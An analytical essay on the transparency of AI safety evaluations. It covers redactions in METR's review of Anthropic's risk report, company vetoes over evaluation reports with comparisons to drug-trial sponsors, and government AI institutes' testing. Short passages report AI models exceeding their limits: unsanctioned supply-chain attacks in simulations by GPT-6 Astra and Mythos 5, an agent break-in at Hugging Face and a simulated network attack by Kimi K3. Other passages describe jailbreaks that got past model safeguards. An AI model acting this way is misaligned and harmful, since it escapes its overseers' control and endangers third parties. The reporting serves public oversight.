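### Two versions of one sentence

METR's access also revealed that Anthropic had given the public a more confident answer than it had given itself.

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026. The 186-page report covers February to July, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, partly because its models now did so well on its best tests that the results were no longer very informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) highlighted Anthropic's statement that Claude was writing a "large majority"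 of the code going into its production systems.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

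The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess. But Anthropic's policy treats its threshold for automated research as crossed if automation has *plausibly* doubled the pace of AI progress, so the best guess matters less than whether a doubling is plausible. Anthropic had privately come very close to writing that it was. A reader with only the public version would have concluded that the models were safely below the threshold.

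The case for secrecy is also weak here. Knowing that Anthropic thought a factor of two was plausible would probably not help a rival build a better model, though Anthropic may have had good reason to hide the measurements behind its estimate.

In its review of this part of the risk report, also published on 5 November, METR judged that Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed that threshold already, but still rated the risk as low. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment alongside Anthropic's policy and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic made its securities filing about the threshold five days after METR's review.

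METR's review appeared almost three months after the risk report. Until then, the public had only the reassuring version of a sentence about how fast things were changing.

### Trade secrets and opaque judgement

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the November redactions in a post on X, which Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press story. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that outsiders would find METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details had commercial value and might help rival labs speed up.

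This argument has some merit, because anyone worried about AI companies racing each other should hesitate before asking one of them to publish its most effective methods. The same problem came up earlier in 2026, when Anthropic attributed a jump in capability to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of that jump, quotes Anthropic calling the interviews both its most direct evidence and the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly".

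Evidence about the speed of research is often sensitive because the details that make it informative are also useful to rivals. To show convincingly that a new training method sped up progress, a company may have to reveal the method. A rival gains little from reading evidence that a model lies or cheats in tests. This difference helps explain why the five cuts to the sabotage report mattered so little while the November cuts mattered so much. It also means that redaction is likely to remain a problem for assessments of research speed even if everyone acts in good faith.

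Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should produce new evidence about risk and publish as much of it as possible. The essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, was written in a personal capacity and published about six weeks before METR's assessment. Cotra thinks it is too early for evaluators to concentrate on verifying companies' safety claims, because most of the claims are too vague to verify and scientists have no settled way to measure whether an advanced AI might try to escape human control. If evaluators published their evidence, readers would still have to trust that they weren't lying, but could form their own view on the difficult scientific judgements.

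Cotra gives three reasons to publish detailed safety evidence. First, companies mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, because sharing it privately with competitors is legally and socially awkward, and they can't agree on common standards without knowing in detail what the others do. Second, scientists outside the companies could contribute, and they have less to gain from rapid progress. Third, others can use the evidence to judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can easily tell whether the evaluator is rigorous or was chosen by the company for being friendly.

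The first of these reasons mostly doesn't conflict with McCandlish's, even though Cotra wants rivals to learn from each other and McCandlish wants to stop them. Cotra's examples are methods of monitoring models and training them to behave well, while Anthropic says it is protecting information that would make competitors faster. A company could publish those methods and keep that information secret, although some of the methods will surely also make competitors faster.

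The argument about judging evaluators is harder to answer. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. It has a good record and disclosed more than it had to, but a less careful evaluator could publish the same kind of report, with the same note about redactions, and readers would have trouble telling the difference.

Cotra accepts that perfect transparency is impossible. She cites METR's own report on the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents as a good example. It described its methods but left out the prompts and code. She thinks a careful reader of that report could interpret the evidence about as well as she could, which is not true of the November assessment. Mowshowitz would also have liked fewer redactions, but would accept them if the alternative was no report. Accepting them seems right for a first attempt, though it gives Anthropic little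 reason to redact less next time.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish certain safety documents, including a report when they release a new model. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

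A developer that redacts information must describe the nature of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. The footnotes in Anthropic's sabotage report, each with a short label, roughly meet this requirement. A developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

The rule gives readers notice of a redaction, but nobody outside the company has to agree that the redaction was necessary. METR's small corrections to Anthropic's labels show why a second reader is useful, but SB 53 doesn't require one. Keeping the full text for five years at least lets the state's attorney general, who enforces the act, check later whether a company's reasons were honest. A company that expects such a check may be more careful about what it calls a trade secret.

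SB 53 would probably not have helped readers of the November assessment. Its redaction rule covers documents that developers publish to comply with the act, but the assessment was METR's own report. Readers learned about the redactions because METR had negotiated the right to disclose them. The rule would not stop an evaluator with a worse contract from publishing a heavily redacted report without saying so.

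The act also requires the largest developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so developers have one less reason to leave things out. But the developers write the summaries, so the state may get no more of the underlying evidence than METR's readers did.

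### A confidential copy for Parliament

A legislature can ask for the full text instead. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic by letter for METR's unredacted report. Faisal reports that the committee also asked for the basis of each redaction and was willing to receive the missing material in another form. The committee gave Anthropic a week to respond.

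Anthropic refused on the last day. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee had asked about each redaction, but White gave one general reason for all of them.

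Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition with their peers above public safety.

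Byrne's argument is stronger. White objects that competitors would benefit, but they would benefit from a confidential copy only if it leaked. Anthropic might reasonably worry about leaks, since a committee of MPs is not bound by the kind of contract METR signed. The company could avoid much of that risk by letting a few members or advisers read the report in its offices, much as the US Government Accountability Office can require officials to read a sensitive draft in front of its staff.

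The committee would also probably need technical advisers, because even METR and Anthropic's own researchers found the evidence hard to interpret. MPs could more easily check whether the redacted passages really contain trade secrets and whether the private version differs from the public one anywhere else.

In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would be harder to refuse than a letter. Neither route would achieve what Cotra wants, because outside scientists still could not examine the evidence. But they would have a second opinion from people who, unlike METR, don't need Anthropic's permission to do another review.

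## Approval rights, vetoes and silent withdrawal

A company with the right to approve a report, as OpenAI had over METR's GPT-5 report, can block it entirely. If nobody announced the evaluation, the public won't know that anything is missing, whereas a redacted report at least shows that someone tested the model. Blocking can therefore mislead the public badly even if every published report is true. A company that can quietly withdraw from an assessment has much the same power. When several parties share an approval right, as governments do when they approve an IPCC summary by consensus, one objection may be enough to block the text.

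### How blocking changes the record

Suppose evaluators test 100 models and find a serious problem in 20. The developers block 60% of the reports that describe a serious problem. They also block 5% of the others, perhaps to protect trade secrets.

| | Serious problem | No serious problem | Total | Problem rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evaluations | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
| Blocked | 12 | 4 | 16 | 75% |
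| Published | 8 | 76 | 84 | 9.5% |

Someone who reads all 84 published reports will conclude that fewer than one model in ten has a serious problem, when the true figure is one in five. The error comes from which reports were published, so reading them more carefully doesn't correct it, even though no evaluator lied and no company changed a sentence.

If *p* is the true problem rate, *b* the share of bad reports that developers block and *c* the share of other reports they block, the published rate is *p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]. When *b* equals *c*, the published rate equals *p*, so developers who blocked reports at random would reduce the number published but leave the average correct. The published rate falls below *p* when developers block bad reports more often than others.

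If the public learns which 16 reports the developers blocked, each block becomes a strong warning about the model, because 12 of the 16 models have a serious problem. That is unfair to the other four, but it gives developers a good reason to block fewer reports. Even disclosing only the number of completed tests would help. If readers know that evaluators finished 100 tests and published 84 reports, eight of which found a serious problem, they can work out that the true rate of serious problems is between 8% and 24%, depending on what the 16 missing reports found.

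Now suppose the blocking is secret, and that there are another 400 models that nobody tested, 20% of which also have a serious problem. The public sees 416 models without a report, of which 92, or 22%, have a problem. That is barely higher than the rate for a model picked at random, so a developer that secretly blocks a damning report attracts almost no extra suspicion. A missing report becomes stronger evidence of a problem as outside testing becomes more common. If there were only 16 untested models, about 48% of the models without a report would have a problem.

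The blocking rates here are made up. Nobody outside the companies knows the real ones for AI, or whether they are above zero.

### Why silence should be bad news

In theory, a veto should be almost useless to a company whose audience is paying attention. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts about a product from buyers who assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman made a similar argument the same year.

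Suppose ten companies each have a different safety score from 1 to 10. They can publish the score or stay silent, but they can't lie about it. If all ten stay silent, the public assumes the average, 5.5, so every company with a 6 or more does better by publishing. That leaves scores of 1 to 5, and the public now assumes a 3 for any silent company, which gives those with a 4 or 5 a reason to publish. The average of the rest falls to 2, so the company with a 3 publishes, and then the company with a 2. Only the company with a 1 stays silent, and the public can infer that it has the lowest score.

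This depends on the public knowing that every company has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are still reluctant to release information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price without changing the earnings. He answered that investors may not know whether the manager has any information to release.

If we add ten untested companies to the example, and their scores would also average 5.5, the companies with scores of 1 to 4 can hide among them. If the public calculates correctly, it will estimate every silent company's score at about 4.6, so a company with a 5 still publishes, but a company with a 1 passes for almost average. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea, that investors who can't tell ignorance from bad news will get only partial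 disclosure. Companies hide less as more of them are tested. If nine companies in ten had a score, only those with a 1 or 2 would stay silent, and the public would estimate their scores at 2.9.

AI is much closer to Dye's case than to Milgrom's. Many models get no outside testing before release, and some evaluators run out of time and give no verdict. A company may also keep a good result private if the report would reveal valuable secrets, an innocent cause of silence that neither version of the example includes.

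The easiest remedy is to tell the public that a test is happening, as Anthropic let METR do during its review of the section on automated research. The company keeps its veto, but the veto is harder to use because the public would notice if the results never appeared.

### The levothyroxine study

Drug companies have long held vetoes over the trials they pay for, so medicine has much better evidence than AI about how such vetoes work. The best-known case began in 1987, when Flint Laboratories asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare its drug Synthroid with three competing versions of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, and both sides expected it to perform best. Rennie (1997) describes the case in *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*.

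Dong's contract said that her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The university's rules forbade such a clause and allowed a sponsor only 30 days to comment, plus 60 if it wanted to file a patent. Dong assumed the clause was routine. University lawyers reassured her that contracts like this had never stopped anyone from publishing.

According to *Generic form of Synthroid offers new choice*, a news item for clinicians, the trial had 22 patients, all women with underactive thyroids. Each woman took all four drugs in random order, spending at least six weeks on each, and the main researchers didn't know who was taking which. By the end of 1990 they had found the four drugs interchangeable. They estimated that switching patients from Synthroid to the alternatives could save $356 million a year.

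Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It alleged scores of faults and complained to the university's leaders, whose two investigations found only minor problems. *JAMA* sent the paper to five reviewers, accepted it and scheduled it for publication on 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it twelve days before. By then the university had a new lawyer and had told the researchers it would not defend them if Boots sued.

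In March 1995 the German company BASF bought Boots's drug business for $1.4 billion. That July, company employees published a reanalysis of Dong's data that reached the opposite conclusion and did not credit her team. The sponsor had stopped the researchers from publishing their study, so for almost two years doctors could read only the sponsor's version.

The company agreed to publication in November 1996, after the *Wall Street Journal* ran a long article and the US Food and Drug Administration concluded in a letter that the company had misbranded Synthroid. *JAMA* published the paper in April 1997, more than six years after the study ended. The Los Angeles Times (1997) put the cost to consumers at more than $2 billion.

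The company's president said he had stopped "a flawed study" that would have endangered patients. That argument has some merit, because a bad study could lead doctors to switch patients to a worse drug. Rennie admitted that the study wasn't perfect. For example, average levels of an important hormone matched across the four drugs, but individual patients' levels differed. But *JAMA* printed the company's letter and the researchers' reply in the same issue as the paper, so a right to comment was enough to get the criticism to readers.

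The veto also made objecting to it difficult. When the American Thyroid Association debated a motion to ask the company to allow publication, its members couldn't judge a paper they hadn't seen. The paper's senior author stayed away, partly because the contract barred him from discussing it. The motion narrowly failed.

The lawyers' reassurance to Dong resembles METR's informal understanding with OpenAI about the GPT-5.6 Sol report. In both cases, one side believed the other would not use a power their written agreement gave it. Dong's belief proved wrong once a result threatened a valuable product.

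### How common such clauses were

In *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg* (2006), the Danish version of a *JAMA* paper, Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues read the protocols of 44 trials that drug companies had started and Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. In 22 trials the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and another 18 had other constraints. None of the published papers mentioned these restrictions.

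In 16 of the trials the sponsor could see results as they came in, and in another 16 it could end the trial at any time for any reason. A sponsor may not need to block a paper if it can stop the trial early enough.

The researchers also looked at 44 protocols from 2004. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post about the study, reports that the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript in 61% of them, up from 50%. The samples are small enough that the rise could easily be chance, but there was no sign of a fall.

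Gornall (2009) reports in *Industry attack on academics* that the researchers used Danish protocols because they couldn't get access to British ones. After they published the paper, a national drug industry body formally accused them of scientific misconduct, although Gornall described the study as apparently uncontroversial.

The earlier group of 44 included only trials that had led to a publication, so any trial that a sponsor had completely blocked from publication was not in the sample. The study therefore shows how often sponsors had the power to block publication, but it can't show how often they used it.

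*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, including unpublished trials, approved in Switzerland, Germany and Canada between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 86% gave the company the right to reject a manuscript or at least review it. The researchers had planned to count these two rights separately, but the wording was often so ambiguous that they had to combine them. This is a serious limitation, because a right to comment is very different from a right to block publication. The ambiguity also suggests that many of the scientists who signed these agreements couldn't have said which right they had granted.

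Researchers published 61% of the trials with such a right and 72% of those whose protocols left them free to publish. This difference is weak evidence that companies were blocking papers, because the second group had only 39 trials. Academics ran most of those with some help from a company, so they differed from the first group in other ways too.

About three quarters of the papers on published trials with an agreement didn't mention it, so readers had little chance of finding out. Twenty-five papers suggested that the authors had been free of constraints, but the protocol contradicted this in 18 of these cases.

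Most universities said they would not grant sponsors an outright veto. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed administrators at 122 US medical schools in 2004 about contracts with industry, and 107 replied. According to Kasenda and colleagues, about 85% said they would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish the results.

Administrators were more willing to accept less visible forms of control. A sponsor that writes the paper and supplies the statistics may have little reason to veto it. Psychiatric News reported from the same survey that half of administrators would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, while 40% would not. Asked whether the sponsor could insert its own statistical analyses, 24% said yes, 47% said no and 29% weren't sure.

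Rennie described two older surveys that give some idea of how often unwelcome results were held up. In a study of US university-industry research centres, 53% of agreements let the sponsor delay publication and 35% let it delete information. In a survey of 2,100 life scientists, almost 20% had delayed publishing by more than six months, and 28% of those, or about one in twenty of everyone surveyed, said one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results. The survey didn't establish whether the sponsors or the scientists had wanted the delay.

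### What the journal editors did

In September 2001 the editors on the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, including those of *JAMA* and *The Lancet*, said they would not publish studies whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Sponsors could still have a fixed period, such as 30 to 60 days, to read a manuscript and file patents. The editors had power because companies and academics both want their trials in famous journals.

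The formal rule was less strict than the announcement. As Kasenda and colleagues quote it, editors "may choose not to consider" an article if the sponsor has claimed control over the right to publish.

Contracts were slow to change. A team at Duke University surveyed 108 medical schools soon afterwards and published the results in 2002. Duke Health reported that at the median school, only 1% of agreements for multi-site trials required that authors have independent access to all the data. Even at schools that coordinated such trials, the figure was 50%.

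Later contracts could be much better than OpenAI's published excerpts, which require written approval and set no deadline. *Safety, reactogenicity, and immunogenicity of a 2-dose Ebola vaccine regimen of Ad26.ZEBOV*, the published plan for a vaccine trial in pregnant women, gives the sponsor 60 days to review an investigator's manuscript and up to 60 more to file a patent. It adds that the sponsor will not dictate changes to scientific content and "does not have the right to suppress information". One weakness is that investigators may publish data from their own site only after the sponsor has published the main results.

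Companies can also influence papers through employees who are co-authors. An author normally has to agree to the final text, so these companies don't need an approval clause. Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012), in *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, sorted 69 trials by the sponsor's role in publishing the results. They classed only three as needing the sponsor's approval, but 56 had a co-author from the sponsor.

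In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in 200 recent trials from leading journals, 87% of which had a co-author employed by the funder. Of the 80 lead academic authors who answered their survey, eight volunteered that their contract let the funder comment but not approve, yet six of them had written the paper with the funder's employees.

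Most of the academics surveyed were happy with the arrangement. Nine reported disagreements with the funder, and only three said it had delayed publication. This may mean that open blocking by funders had become rare, but the survey could reach only academics whose trials had been published. One respondent mentioned another report that the sponsor had not approved.

Matheson (2016), in *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing*, notes that the editors' rules still let companies own and analyse the data and hire commercial teams to write the papers. He considers compulsory trial registration one of the rules' most important measures. Registration directly addresses Dye's problem, because the public learns that a trial exists before anyone knows the result and can then ask what happened to it. Under the SPIRIT guidelines for trial protocols, researchers should also disclose any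 publication restrictions in the protocol, where ethics committees and funders can object to them.

AI has no equivalent of journal editors. Companies and evaluators publish on their own websites, so no outside editor can refuse a report because of the contract behind it. A public register of evaluations would be easier to adopt than this editorial check, and it wouldn't require anyone to reveal a finding.

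### METR's 2026 pilot

The four companies in METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had no right to approve it, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, explicitly as notice rather than for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. Government auditors give the bodies they audit a similar right to comment, but with more time.

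The companies had other powers, and METR was frank that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Its account gives several reasons.

A company's most important right was to withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. It could apparently read METR's private report on it first, so it effectively had a veto over the use of its own evidence. xAI isn't in the published report, and readers can't tell whether METR never asked it to take part, it declined, or it withdrew.

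Companies could redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only where it thought it was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting supporting details without any note in the text. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies.

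METR's own caution also shaped the report. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. That rule is sensible for any claim, but if METR applied it more strictly to unflattering claims than to flattering ones, the report would be slightly too favorable to the companies. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably made it easier for them to take part, but it removes the pressure in Milgrom's argument, where the best company publishes to stand out and the others have to follow.

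A summary can easily omit these terms. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, presents the assessment as the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk so far, but doesn't mention that companies could withdraw silently.

The main defence of the terms is that the companies would not have joined without them. METR doesn't quite claim this, but it says its need for strong working relationships influenced its decision to offer the silent exit. The defence is plausible, because no law required the companies to take part and METR was asking for a lot of private access in a process nobody had tried before. As a commenter on METR's announcement wrote, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

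In the worked example, 100 evaluations with a veto would make eight serious problems public, the same number as 40 evaluations without one, provided that developers who refuse to take part without a veto are no more likely than the others to have a problem. By this rough measure, a veto is worth granting only if more than 60% of developers would otherwise refuse, which is plausible for a first pilot with four large companies. A blocked evaluation also has some value, because the developer learns about the problem and may fix it.

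But a company's refusal to take part can be more visible than a silent withdrawal, if the evaluator is free to name the companies it invited. The defence also gets weaker each time the companies take part, because they know what to expect and would find it more awkward to stop. METR said it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

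An earlier exit deadline would fix much of the problem with little burden on the companies. If a company had to decide whether to stay before it saw its private report, it could still withdraw over security or staff time, but it couldn't wait to see whether the findings were bad. It could still redact trade secrets. METR could also publish the list of participants on the day of the deadline, so that readers could see which companies left later.

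## Company review of evaluations by government AI institutes

Government institutes mostly have to persuade companies to cooperate, as METR did with the four companies in its pilot. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. None of these agreements appears to be public, so outsiders don't know whether a developer may comment on a government report, cut passages from it or block its publication.

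### What the institutes say about publication

In February 2024, the UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information (AI Safety Institute, 2024). It did not explain who decides what is proprietary. The developer is the obvious party to ask, so developers probably see at least part of a draft. The institute also kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and described itself as a secondary check, not a regulator.

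The institute did not name the developers in its first published results, in May 2024. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that the institute tested five leading models and called them red, purple, green, blue and yellow. The results showed that several models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but did not identify which ones. Anonymity protects a developer from embarrassment almost as much as a veto would, but still allows the finding to be published.

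The institute now names models in its reports, but the government won't say which models the institute has tested. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same pre-release access that Google DeepMind gave it for Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on such things because of commercial and security sensitivities, and that the institute aims to publish results where possible. Keeping the list of tested models private probably protects developers better than any redaction, since an unwelcome result can go unpublished without the public noticing.

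CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, when CAISI was called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements cover tests before and after release, some in classified settings, and developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. The May 2026 announcement doesn't mention publishing results or what a developer may do to a draft. A clause on who may edit a report contains no trade secrets, so both governments could publish theirs with little harm.

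The UK AI Security Institute publishes some of its work jointly with a developer. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* promises the institute priority technical access to the company's models, and a separate research agreement provides for joint publications, according to the institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. As in drug trials, co-authorship gives the company a say over the text. That is fine for research on monitoring methods, but it would be a poor way to publish an evaluation of the company's Gemini models.

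### Reports made with the developer's help

The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, but published their joint reports afterwards, in November and December 2024 respectively. The Sonnet report included the criticism that publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, had usually worked on the version the US institute tested. The institutes added that this was consistent with earlier research on other AI systems. This context was fair, but a developer would also have asked for it, and outsiders can't tell whose idea it was.

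The UK institute's 2026 findings on cooperating companies' models could be quite damaging. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not verify the final version, and the public learned of both the jailbreak and the unverified fix.

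On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that the target relies on. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release. In October the institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack on its own initiative during one of its tests.

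### Reports made without it

CAISI can test most leading Chinese models without asking their developers, because anyone can download them. In 2025 it compared several DeepSeek models with American ones. When evaluators used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST announced the results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind."

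Later findings were more favorable to the Chinese companies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* described Moonshot AI's model as the most capable from a Chinese developer at the time of its release. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, CAISI judged in 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier but more cost-efficient than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

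The eight-month estimate shows where a developer's comments could help. DeepSeek had put the gap at three to six months. The UK institute, looking only at hacking, found that V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. All three estimates could be right, since they measure different things. If CAISI printed DeepSeek's objections next to its own answers, as GAO does with those of federal agencies, readers could more easily see why the estimates differ.

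The two institutes worked together again on Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with hacking and that its safeguards did not prevent this. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The UK institute had apparently used the same simulation to test GPT-5.5.

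The reports on cooperating companies are not obviously gentler about the facts. The institutes reported broken safeguards at companies that cooperated and at companies that did not. The clearest difference in tone comes from Lutnick, a politician who did not run the tests. Reports on cooperating companies can also cover a fix. OpenAI heard about its jailbreak in time to respond before release, so readers learned of the weakness and the claimed repair together. The Kimi K3 findings included no claimed repair.

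These comparisons can't isolate the effect of company review. A cooperating developer may supply a version without safeguards or explain how its safeguards work, which lets evaluators ask different questions. The models also differ, and DeepSeek's safeguards may have been worse. Politics also matters because CAISI is part of a department that openly wants American companies to win. Finally, the British institute wrote most of the recent reports on American models and the American institute wrote most of those on Chinese models, so even a real difference in style might come from the institutes rather than from company review.

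### Governments as readers before release

Governments can also receive a company's model or documents before the public does. In June 2026, President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary framework for such early access (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026). Developers could give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The order bars using this process as a basis for compulsory licensing and gives the government no right to edit a company's system card.

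The government can influence a release without a formal veto. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government asked for time to assess it. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. The government had temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June, which probably made its requests harder to refuse.

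The White House framework for testing AI models is secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a developer may dispute the government's assessment, or whether either side may publish that assessment.

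The European Union relies more on documents. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it helps a company show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter must write a Model Report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. The report covers the risks, the tests, the safeguards and why the company considers the model acceptable to release. Companies must give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees such models, by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact it only if national security law requires them to.

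A company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version without delay and the Office believes the company is acting in good faith. The Office may therefore first see the full report three weeks after the model's release, too late to comment on a draft. The Code does not let the Office rewrite the report or stop its publication. The company also writes the public summary, which it must publish only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

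The Office has much more power over the model than over the text. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to use its powers under the AI Act to demand further information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its sale. If the Office complained about a misleading summary, the company would probably correct it, but mainly because of what the Office could do to the model.

The Code also gives outside evaluators some protection. Companies must include evaluators' available reports in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows, while leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their own findings. Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access for testing but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

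### Results that governments have not published

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced unreleased models. It had published only a handful of reports. All the model evaluations since mid-2025 in NIST's list of updates are of Chinese models. The list may be incomplete, and companies may have described some of the other results in their system cards. But CAISI's own recent reports contain a lot of information about the weaknesses of Chinese models and almost none about those of American models.

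Britain has a similar gap. MeriTalk reported that when Anthropic launched the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the company said the UK institute had tested the model and shared the results with its American counterpart. The AI Security Institute's list of posts includes the joint report on the upgraded version that November, but no report on the original. Nothing suggests that the results were alarming or that Anthropic blocked their publication. The institute may have been too busy to write them up.

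The usual reasons for redaction, such as trade secrets and public safety, can also justify keeping some government results private. The AI Security Institute argues that evaluations help governments prepare for risks, and officials can use a result for that without publishing it. None of these reasons requires a government to hide that it tested a model already on sale.

Secrecy also makes the government's own mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the head of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the standards while government agencies keep the final decision. Outside scientists still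 couldn't check the results, but officials would get a second opinion from people cleared to read the evidence.

### Whether institutes can afford to offend developers

An institute that needs companies' permission to test their models has a reason not to embarrass them. A company can withdraw its cooperation at any time, and Anthropic apparently did so in September 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had not given the UK institute access to the model before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations. This was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from pre-release testing.

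Anthropic had not explained the decision. British officials reportedly saw it as part of a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The US government had briefly barred foreign users from Anthropic's models in June, so this explanation seems at least as likely as the possibility that Anthropic was punishing the institute for the report it had recently published on Mythos 5's unsanctioned behaviour.

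The usual reply to the objection is that, without voluntary access, the institutes could test only public models. This argument is strong for closed models such as GPT-6 Astra. An institute can download an open-weight Chinese model and retrain it to remove the safeguards, but it can't do that to a model that runs only on the developer's computers. Without voluntary access, it would also find problems only after release, when criminals could already have used a jailbreak like the one in GPT-5.5.

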